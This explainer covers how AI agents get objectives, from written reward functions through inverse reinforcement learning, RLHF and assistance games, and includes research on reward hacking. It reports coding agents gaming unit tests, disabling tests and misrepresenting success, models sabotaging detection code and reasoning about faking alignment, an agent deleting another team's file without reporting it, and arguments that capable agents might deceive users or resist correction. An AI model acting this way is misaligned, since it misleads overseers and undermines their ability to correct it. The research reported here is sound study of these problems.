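# Learning an agent's objective from people instead of writing it down: demonstrations, comparisons and assistance games

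## Rewards, policies and the ways to give an agent an objective

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, such as a thermostat, a chess program or a house-cleaning robot. Designers usually give an agent its objective as a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each situation or action. A general-purpose algorithm then looks for behaviour that makes the total of those numbers as large as possible. Reinforcement learning is the family of methods that do this by trial and error. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, likens the arrangement to a compiler. Nobody can program every movement of a robot in a cluttered kitchen by hand, so the designer writes a short description of the goal and the algorithm turns it into behaviour.

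A designer can write down an agent's reward as a formula, a program or a test, which is called a specified reward. Alternatively, the agent can infer the reward from what people do, choose and say, which is called reward learning. Explaining the arguments for preferring one over the other requires a little mathematics.

### States, actions and returns

A household robot might clean the floors and make the coffee. At each moment, the state $s$ of the home includes where the robot is, which patches of floor are dirty, and whether there is coffee in the pot. The robot picks an action $a$, such as driving to the kitchen or switching on its suction, and the home moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $T(s' \mid s, a)$. The outcome is uncertain because, for example, suction sometimes misses dirt. The reward function assigns a number $R(s, a)$ to each state and action. The states, actions, transition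 probabilities and reward function, together with a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends only on the present state and action, not on how the home reached the present state.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, given what the agent has observed. Its score is the discounted return,

$$R(s_0, a_0) + \gamma R(s_1, a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2, a_2) + \dots$$

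With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same reward now. The optimal policy has the highest expected return. An algorithm can find it by computing the value of each action, $Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\,V(s')$, where $V(s')$ is the value of the best action available in $s'$. It starts with guesses for $V$, then recomputes $Q$ and $V$ in turn until the values converge. The robot then takes the action with the highest $Q$ in each state.

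This procedure does not check whether $R$ is what the household wanted. Suppose the designer awards one point for each patch of dirt the robot collects, and the floor has three patches, one step apart. A robot that cleans up and stops earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. A robot that then dumps one patch of dirt back onto the carpet, collects it, and repeats this forever earns about 3.45 more. The optimal policy for this reward is therefore to dump and re-clean. Russell and Norvig (1995) gave an early version of this example in a footnote to *Artificial Intelligence*, the field's standard textbook. They wrote that if success is measured by the amount of dirt cleaned up, some clever agent will bring in a load every morning. They added that one really wants to measure how clean the floor is, but that this is harder to determine than the weight of the dirt.

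Course slides from the University of Washington (2022) consider an obvious fix, a large penalty for dumping. In the example, any penalty above 0.9 is enough, because in each cycle the robot takes the penalty now and earns one point a step later, which is discounted to 0.9. But the penalty covers only the way of making dirt that the designer thought of. A robot that knocks over a flowerpot and vacuums up the soil avoids the penalty because it hasn't dumped anything. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an agent scores highly on the reward in use but fails to do what its designers wanted.

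The worry is older than reinforcement learning. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) warned people who use such machinery to make sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. He was writing about machines whose action is so fast and irrevocable that people lack the information to step in before it is complete, a condition that later quotations tend to shorten. The harm a wrong reward does depends a good deal on how soon somebody notices and whether they can still do anything about it. If a vacuum robot dumps dirt in front of its owner, for example, the owner will soon switch it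 off.

### Hidden states and beliefs

So far the robot has seen the whole state of the home, but a real robot's camera covers only one room. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, handles this by adding a set of observations and the probability $P(o \mid s)$ of each observation $o$ in each state $s$. The model came from operations research, and *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman, 1994) described it for AI researchers interested in planning.

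Since the robot cannot see the state, it keeps a belief $b$, a probability distribution over the states the home might be in. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it revises the belief by Bayes' rule:

$$b'(s') \propto P(o \mid s') \sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s).$$

The sum is the probability the robot gave to $s'$ before looking, and the factor in front is the probability of what it then saw if $s'$ is the true state. If the robot thought the kitchen was probably clean but the dust sensor in the hall has just fired, it gives more weight to states in which crumbs have been trodden through from the kitchen. Hadfield-Menell reviews the classic result that an optimal policy needs nothing from the robot's history except its current belief. Standard algorithms can find an optimal policy for an MDP in time that grows moderately with its size, but POMDPs are PSPACE-complete, so in practice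 only small ones can be solved exactly.

Like dirt, what the person wants can be an unseen part of the state. The reward parameters, written $\theta$, determine which reward function is the person's, and the robot's belief can range over $\theta$ as well. The robot can then treat the person's behaviour as an observation and apply Bayes' rule to it, as it does to a dust sensor's readings. To do so, it needs a model of the person that gives the probability of each piece of behaviour for each $\theta$.

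### People who mostly choose what they prefer

The commonest such model assumes noisily rational choice. People pick better options more often, with probability proportional to the exponential of the option's value:

$$P(a \mid \theta) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \text{value of } a \text{ under } \theta).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how reliably the person chooses the option they value more. Suppose the robot watches someone take either coffee or tea each morning, and assumes the person is either a coffee lover, who values coffee at 1 and tea at 0, or a tea lover, who has the values reversed. With $\beta = 2$, the coffee lover takes coffee about 88% of the time and the tea lover takes it about 12% of the time. If the robot starts by giving the two possibilities equal probability, it will put probability 0.88 on the coffee lover after seeing the person take coffee once, and 0.98 after seeing it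 on two mornings. If the person then takes tea on the third morning, the probability falls back to 0.88.

At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, so both possibilities predict the same behaviour and the robot's belief never changes, however long it watches. When $\beta$ is very large, the person almost always takes the best option, and the robot can be nearly certain of the preference after seeing one cup. In the limit, coffee on Monday and tea on Tuesday would have probability zero for either kind of person, and Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero. Because $\beta$ multiplies the values, halving it and doubling every value leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so choices alone cannot separate a careful person with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

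### The case for learning the objective

In 1998, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed inferring a reward from observed behaviour, the reverse of reinforcement learning, which computes behaviour from a reward. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL. Part of the motive was scientific, since the rewards that animals and people act on cannot be observed directly. The other motive was practical, since some rewards are hard to specify. *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving, where it is hard to write down how a driver trades one aim off against another. Human drivers make these trade-offs all the time without stating them, but a designer would have to list every consideration and weight it. *Learning from humans* (The Gradient, 2018) points out that this means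 deciding exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs.

The main reason to infer a reward instead of copying behaviour is that a reward remains valid after changes that make a copied policy fail. If someone moves the sofa, a robot following a memorised cleaning route will run into it, but a reward for clean floors still applies.

Russell later made a broader argument, which *Human Compatible* (2019) states as three principles: the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, the machine starts out uncertain what those are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) explains the reasoning. Nearly all AI follows a "standard model" in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it. Outside games and laboratories, people have very little chance of stating their objectives completely and correctly.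 A more capable machine pursues a faulty objective more effectively, and may take steps to stop anyone from interfering. Machines should therefore pursue the objectives people actually hold, and treat what people do as evidence of those objectives. On this view, a written reward is an extreme special case, suitable when it is reasonable to suppose the designer got everything relevant right.

An uncertain robot could average the possible rewards, weighted by its beliefs, and maximise the result as a single fixed reward. Russell accepts this when nothing can resolve the uncertainty, but not when more evidence can arrive. Suppose the robot gives probability 0.6 to the coffee lover. Under the averaged reward, coffee is worth 0.6 and tea 0.4, so it makes coffee. If it can ask first and get a truthful answer, it will always make the right drink, and if asking reduces its reward by 0.1, it can expect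 0.9. A robot that treated the average as fixed would have no reason to ask.

### The case for writing it down

A written reward has advantages. An engineer can read it, test it before the robot runs, and trace a bad decision to a particular line. It also stays the same until somebody edits it, whereas a learned reward shifts with its data. A week of house guests who drink only tea can change a household robot's estimate of what its owner wants, without anyone deciding that it should. In chess, the objective doesn't need to be learned because the rules define winning exactly, and Russell grants that a fixed objective may suit puzzles and games.

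Above all, learning a reward from people requires a theory of human psychology, which writing one down does not. Hadfield-Menell notes that enough data will reveal how the environment works, but no amount will reveal a person's goal without some assumption about how goals produce behaviour. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every behaviour optimal, so it fits any observations. The assumptions are also easy to get wrong. A machine that watched someone blunder and lose a chess game, and assumed the player was perfectly rational, might conclude that the player preferred to lose. Modelling people as making random errors helps with blunders, but Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, argue that such a model can still fail when people are learning what they want. When someone tries each tea in a new box, for example, their choices don't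 show which tea they prefer.

An example from Hadfield-Menell applies to the household robot. Its owner usually orders rich, high-calorie coffees but sometimes orders a lighter one to stay within a weekly calorie budget. The robot has no way to represent the budget, so it can only interpret the light orders as mistakes. It starts correcting them and serves rich coffee every day. More data makes this worse, because the robot becomes more confident in the wrong conclusion. A robot that followed the written rule "make what was ordered" would have done better.

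These are strong points, though some also have drawbacks. Reading a formula shows what is in it but not what is missing. The reward for collected dirt is one line long, yet its flaw appears only when someone works out the best policy. If a reward never drifts, its errors persist too. Reward learning, however, still requires people to write things down. Abbeel and Ng assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features, which somebody has to choose. A Bayesian robot needs a prior belief and a $\beta$. If the list of possible rewards leaves out the calorie budget, that is also a specification error, and it is harder to spot than a bad formula.

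### Wanting coffee, and three routes to an objective

Even if the robot learns its owner's reward function correctly, it should not simply adopt that function as its own. People's behaviour conveys a desire for coffee, but as Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) write in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, "we don't want the robot to want coffee!" The owner's reward is high when the owner has coffee. If the robot copies the function and puts itself in the owner's place, the reward is high when the robot has coffee, and the robot's best policy might be to take all the coffee for itself. The robot should instead use a reward function that is high when *the owner* has coffee, regardless of which of them is acting.

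That still leaves open when the robot should learn the reward and how firmly it should stick to the reward it has learned. There are three main approaches.

The designer can write the reward as a formula, which the agent then optimises. The formula has to include, from the start, all the information the agent will ever have about what people want. Such formulas have failed in games and coding tests as well as in textbook examples.

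Another way to give an agent an objective is to learn a reward from people and then optimise it. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) learns the reward from demonstrations. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns it from comparisons. People say which of two pieces of behaviour is better, a network called a reward model learns to predict how highly they would rate new behaviour, and a policy is then trained to score well on that model. The most ambitious version of the idea was to run IRL on a huge record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and train an AI to maximise the resulting reward. Lawrence Chan recalls this in *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* (2026) as a "very naive sketch" from the years before large language models. Once learning stops, the learned reward is fixed like a written one, and the optimiser can exploit its errors in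 the same way.

**Helping while uncertain about the reward.** Here the robot acts on its belief about $\theta$ while the person is still around to supply evidence. The assistance game formalizes this: person and robot share one reward, which only the person knows. The owner can show the robot where the spare coffee is, and the robot can ask what the button with the steam symbol does. Plain IRL rules out such exchanges by assuming that the person acts efficiently, as if alone. *AssistanceZero* (2025) presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF that accounts for both the interaction and the uncertainty. The theory is still young. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for a version in which the two parties meet repeatedly. The robot also has to plan over beliefs,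 which is as computationally demanding as solving a POMDP, and it depends on its model of the person for as long as it runs.

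## Rewards written by hand: a boat race and coding tests

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained a reinforcement-learning agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. Most players think the aim is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. The agent's reward was the score. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei describe the result in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each lap so that they had just reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but on average it scored 20% more than human players, and more than a boat could earn by completing the course normally.

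The researchers had put the game into a benchmark for racing games because they reasonably assumed the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The targets lie along the route, so people who race hit them on the way, and their scores rise as they progress. This correlation depends on people already knowing that the aim of a boat race is to finish, but the agent had only the score to go on.

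Google DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as an example of reward shaping, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to a goal to make learning easier. Shaping can change which policy is optimal, but Ng, Harada and Russell found a form in 1999 that does not. The designer gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, such as the distance the boat has covered along the course, and pays

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

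for each move from $s$ to $s'$. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), the payments over a whole trip add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start. A boat that gains ten points going forward loses ten coming back, so a full circle earns nothing. The CoastRunners targets pay out every time they reappear, so circling pays for as long as the game lasts.

Even a small reward of this kind can keep an agent from its goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a reward function that assigns a small reward to a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. The goal has a far larger reward, but reaching it commits the agent to a very long time in a state with little reward. An agent that maximises its average reward therefore stops at the intermediate step and never reaches the goal.

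### How designers write rewards

A reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else describes many tasks exactly, but an untrained agent may never succeed, and then it has nothing to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards, train an agent, watch what it does and adjust the numbers. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, and 92% said they had designed their most recent reward by trial and error.

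They also watched 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, just over half of them doctoral students, design a reward in a one-hour session. The task was a small grid world called Hungry Thirsty, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent should avoid being hungry for as many of its 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and on each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. A reward consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

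A reward of 1 whenever the agent is not hungry, and 0 otherwise, would have been a good answer, and every available algorithm could learn from it. Yet 97% of the participants added rewards for something else. When food and water were in opposite corners, only 47% of the submitted rewards still made the intended behaviour optimal.

One participant reasoned that being neither hungry nor thirsty was best, that being both was worst, and that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger. They set the rewards to 1 for neither, −1 for both, 0.3 for hungry only and −0.35 for thirsty only. The optimal policy under these sensible-looking rewards is to stand at the water and drink forever, which leaves the agent hungry but not thirsty and earns 0.3 per step. In the smaller of the two grids used, the food can be up to nine steps away. At that distance, even a trip on which the agent does not get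 thirsty before it arrives earns 2.7 on the way out, about 10 while eating and −9 on the way back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

Booth and colleagues trace the mistake to how participants chose rewards. Most of them (83%) rewarded each situation according to how good it was, but the algorithm adds up rewards over time. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

The participants also tended to fit the reward to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 whose rewards worked in the easier layouts and who had tried more than one reward, 68% had discarded one that, with at least one standard algorithm, did much better than the one they submitted. In a separate computer experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them performed, then changed the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 and ranked them again. The correlation between the two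 rankings was only 0.07.

This was one toy task, and many of the experts were students. But real tasks rarely have so few numbers to set (this one had four) or a known right answer. Booth and colleagues think their results support treating a written reward as evidence of what its designer wants, an approach that a later section covers.

Language models can now do much of the trial and error. In a method called Eureka, a model writes eight reward functions as Python code, a separate training run tests each one, and the model revises the best using feedback from the run. In one run on a button-pressing task, the eight rewards produced robots with success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six such methods, and two of its authors also watched the trained robots. In a simulated care task, one robot scored well at scratching a patient's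 itch but at one point pressed on the arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Of 67 policies trained to make a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine earned over 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark's reward was part of the problem, since the researchers scripted one robot to hop facing backwards and another to rock in place, and both earned about as much.

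Some errors in driving rewards are harder to see by watching the car. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) compared how reward functions from published research score two trips. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it stays parked. Of the nine reward functions whose totals they could work out, seven gave the crash trip a higher total.

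It is easy to write such a reward by accident. Suppose the car earns 1 per kilometre and loses 3 for a collision. Crashing halfway through a ten-kilometre trip earns 5 − 3 = 2, and parking earns 0. Raising the penalty to 100 puts the two trips in the right order but still sets a price on crashes. If $p$ is the probability of arriving safely, driving and parking come out equal when

$$10p + (5 - 100)(1 - p) = 0,$$

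which gives $p \approx 0.905$. A car that crashes on almost one trip in ten, or once every 100 kilometres, therefore scores as well as a car that never leaves the garage.

Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the nine published rewards and compared the results with US accident rates. Even by the strictest of the nine, a car would be acceptable if it crashed 2,000 times as often as their rough estimate for a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where road standards do not apply. Designers also have a practical reason to keep penalties low, because an agent that drives badly may learn never to move if crashes are penalized heavily. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves.

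All eight research groups that described their design process had used trial and error. With this method, people can see when a car drives in circles, but it is much harder to notice that a reward weighs crashes badly against kilometres driven until someone does the arithmetic.

### Two theorems about imperfect rewards

More careful designers would avoid some of these mistakes, but they would still leave things out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an omission becomes very harmful. In their model, the world has several attributes, and a person values having more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot maximises a proxy, a reward that stands in for what the person values. The proxy rises with some of the attributes but doesn't depend on at least one of the others.

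Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. If the system starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, optimisation might go like this:

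| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, increasing the proxy also increases the true value, so anyone who checked the system at that stage would be pleased with it. Later, the true value falls below where it began while the proxy keeps rising.

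Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives the conditions under which the loss has no limit. It assumes that, for every level of true value $u$, the possible states worth at least $u$ form a closed and bounded region, so that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than $u$. Then, however low $u$ is, fully optimising any incomplete proxy takes the true value below $u$, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Conversely, if the region is unbounded for some $u$, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can fully optimise while the true value keeps returning to at least $u$.

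Intuitively, once resources run short, the robot can increase the attributes included in the proxy only by taking resources from those left out. With diminishing returns, each gain is worth less than the last and each loss does more harm. In the table, the damage stops because diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, which is why the theorem needs an attribute that can fall a long way. The theorem also assumes that all attributes compete for the same resources, so it does not cover an omitted attribute that requires no resources to preserve.

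The theorem assumes that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a person can make steady gains by repeatedly replacing the proxy with one based on whatever matters most at the time. This works if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. Wiener worried that machines would act too fast for people to step in.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked whether a proxy can be so good that improving it never makes things worse. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the true reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ for its expected return under the proxy. They call the pair hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ that the rewards rank in opposite orders:

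$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

They illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only cleaning the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. If it rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not. This proxy never ranks fewer clean rooms above more, though it sometimes ranks them equally.

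The pair becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the kitchen is worth 1 to the owner and 0 under the proxy. Cleaning only the attic, and only if a coin lands heads, is worth 0.5 on average under both. The owner therefore prefers the clean kitchen, but the coin toss scores higher under the proxy.

Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. A policy's return is a weighted sum, $J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} R(s,a)\,F^{\pi}(s,a)$, where $F^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the discounted number of times the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. A reward function therefore acts like a direction in the space of these counts, and a policy's return rises as its counts move that way. If two directions differ even slightly,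 some small step goes up along one and down along the other. Slightly changing a random policy's probabilities can produce that step. A finite list of policies leaves gaps between their counts, and Skalse and colleagues proved that some useful unhackable proxy then always exists. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy does not prevent hacking, because they still leave room for small steps.

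The proof covers worlds with finitely many states and actions. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is very strict, and a reward that counts as hackable may never be hacked. They point out that an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, yet a policy that did so and left the dishes dirty would be enough to make the dishwashing reward hackable.

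*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, from Laidlaw and colleagues, that is closer to what people worry about. The definition starts from a reference policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the reference policy. CoastRunners fits this definition well if the reference policy is how people normally play.

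### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a designer can write a reward that is very close to the real objective. If a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can compare an agent's answer with it. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a language model whose training relied heavily on such verifiable rewards. An experimental version, R1-Zero, learned only from written rules that rewarded it for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. For programming problems, a program checked the model's code by running it on test cases.

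For each problem, the model wrote a group of answers, and the training algorithm compared the reward $r_i$ of each answer with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}.$$

Training then made the answers with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. Suppose 4 answers out of 16 are right and earn 1, and the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so $A_i$ is 1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. DeepSeek did not use a learned reward model at this stage because the model being trained can learn to exploit one during large-scale training, a problem that comes up again with chat assistants.

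A right answer can still come from bad reasoning, which a proof checker catches by checking every step. In Lean, the proof checker mathematicians use most, the author writes both the theorem and its proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if each step follows from the axioms by fixed rules. The reward is 1 if the kernel accepts the proof and 0 if it does not. This reward matches almost exactly what it means to prove a theorem, so an agent has very little to exploit.

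The remaining errors are mostly in how the theorem is stated. In Lean, for example, subtracting 3 from 2 in the natural numbers gives 0, and so does dividing by zero. Someone who forgets this can state a theorem that is easier than the one they meant, or different from it. The designer also has to forbid the agent from adding its own axioms, and the kernel could contain a bug. But people can look for these faults before training starts, and a theorem's statement is usually far shorter than its proof.

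Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof with a proof checker, and the system reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. According to TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, it learned through "continual interaction with a formal proving system". In 2026, mathematicians also used checkers to verify much harder results. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026) reported that on November 20 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for a person to check by reading. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, after several independent checks, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*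 (November 2026). A 76,000-line version followed on November 25, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed it by computer in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Lean's kernel accepts both versions equally because its rules don't cover length or clarity, so its acceptance is only a proxy for someone who wants a proof they can learn from.

### Unit tests and the agents that game them

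No comparable checker exists for whether a program does what its user needs, so programmers rely on unit tests, which run a piece of code on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the right ones. A program that merely stores the right outputs will also pass. The tests often run on the same machine as the agent's code, which may be able to interfere with them.

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025), Anthropic researchers studied what a model learns from cheating on coding tests. They gave a pretrained language model documents that described ways to cheat, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. One trick was to end the program early with the signal for success, before any test could fail. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in situations unrelated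 to passing tests. When the researchers asked it to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work 12% of the time. When they asked it a simple question about its goals, in half of its answers it reasoned about pretending to be aligned.

The researchers then told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It went on cheating, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. This suggests that much of the harm came from the model learning to do something it classed as forbidden. The researchers had picked vulnerable tasks and supplied the tricks, so their figures show what can happen once a model has learned to cheat, not how often models learn to cheat in ordinary training.

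Measured rates are lower in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* finds that agents seriously misrepresented their success in around 2% of 8,600 real sessions. Some agents reasoned that they should not disable a test and then quietly disabled it. Rates can be much higher when the incentive is explicit. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated.

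In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, describes the test, which has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. It covers more than coding tests. In one scenario, the agent has to free up space in a storage area that several teams share. One agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the rates for its newest model reports, and InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) adds those for several others:

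| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% | InternetUA |
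| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% | InternetUA |

Cheating rates vary enough to suggest that heavy cheating is avoidable, although the rates alone do not show what the developers with lower rates did differently. The rates also depend on the setting. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute gave five leading models a set of cybersecurity tasks in July 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked.

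### The dispute over the Era of Experience

David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning, want to use rewards of this kind far beyond mathematics and code. Their paper *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) predicts that agents will reach superhuman ability by learning mainly from their own experience. They argue that if people score an agent's plans by reading them, the agent cannot discover plans that are better than the scorers can recognise. They think the reward should instead come from measured consequences in the world, such as exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

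Silver and Sutton expect rewards to adapt to user feedback rather than stay fixed to one measurement. If a user said they wanted to get fitter, a neural network would turn their heart rate, sleep and step counts into a reward, and their feedback would then adjust the network. Silver and Sutton think people could correct a bad reward in the same way. If an agent were making too many paperclips, people would show concern, and its reward would change long before it used up the Earth's resources.

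Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, replied the same month in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Byrnes agrees that such agents could become very capable, which is why he is worried. If the reward ultimately depends on the user's approval, a capable agent could get that approval by deceiving or pressuring the user. Adjusting the reward after each failure works while the agent is too weak to hide its behavior. A stronger agent that expects a correction to reduce its reward has a reason to conceal the problem or prevent the correction.

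The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people will notice a bad reward while they can still change it. Today's coding agents offer some evidence for each side. Developers have reduced cheating to about 1% of runs in Gray Swan's test, which suggests that correction can work. But agents that deny cheating or quietly disable a test already make errors harder to find, and they are much weaker than the agents Byrnes has in mind.

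Byrnes also has the stronger argument about measurements. Grounding a reward in the world helps establish that a result happened, but someone still has to choose which results count. Heart rate, sleep and step counts don't measure whether the person enjoys their day, so they are an incomplete proxy of the kind Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analysed. The user's feedback could supply the missing information, but the agent would then still be learning part of its reward from a person.

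## Rewards inferred from observed behaviour: drivers and their routes

Drivers reveal some of their preferences each time they choose a route, because they trade time against tolls, hills, bad surfaces and awkward turns. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) can estimate the reward behind these choices from a record of the routes and a road map. Rudolf Kálmán posed a version of the problem in 1964, as inverse optimal control, long before Russell's proposal.

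Suppose drivers can take route A, which takes 20 minutes and has a toll, or route B, which takes 25 minutes and is free. If each minute of driving has a reward of −1, the toll has a reward of $-t$, where $t$ is the most extra minutes a driver would accept to avoid paying it. The task is to work out $t$ from the routes drivers take.

### Choices as inequalities

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, started by assuming that the demonstrator always acts optimally. If a commuter always takes B, then B must be at least as good as A for that commuter, so $25 \le 20 + t$ and avoiding the toll is worth at least five minutes. Every value of $t$ from five upwards fits the commuter's choices equally well.

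The general version has one such inequality for each state and each action the demonstrator passed up. Label the actions so that the demonstrator takes $a_1$ in every state, and write $P_a$ for the table of transition probabilities under action $a$. If $R$ lists the reward of each state, the value of following the demonstrator's policy satisfies $V = R + \gamma P_{a_1} V$, which gives $V = (I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R$. The policy is optimal if no other action leads, on average, to more valuable states, so that $P_{a_1} V \ge P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives the condition that The Gradient quotes from Ng and Russell:

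$$(P_{a_1} - P_a)(I - \gamma P_{a_1})^{-1} R \ge 0 \quad \text{for every other action } a.$$

The conditions are linear in the unknown $R$, so linear programming can find solutions. Solutions always exist, including the all-zero reward, so Ng and Russell added two rules for choosing among them. They limited the size of the rewards and preferred those that make the demonstrator's action better than the next best one by a wide margin. They also subtracted a penalty of $\lambda$ times the total size of the rewards to keep the solution simple.

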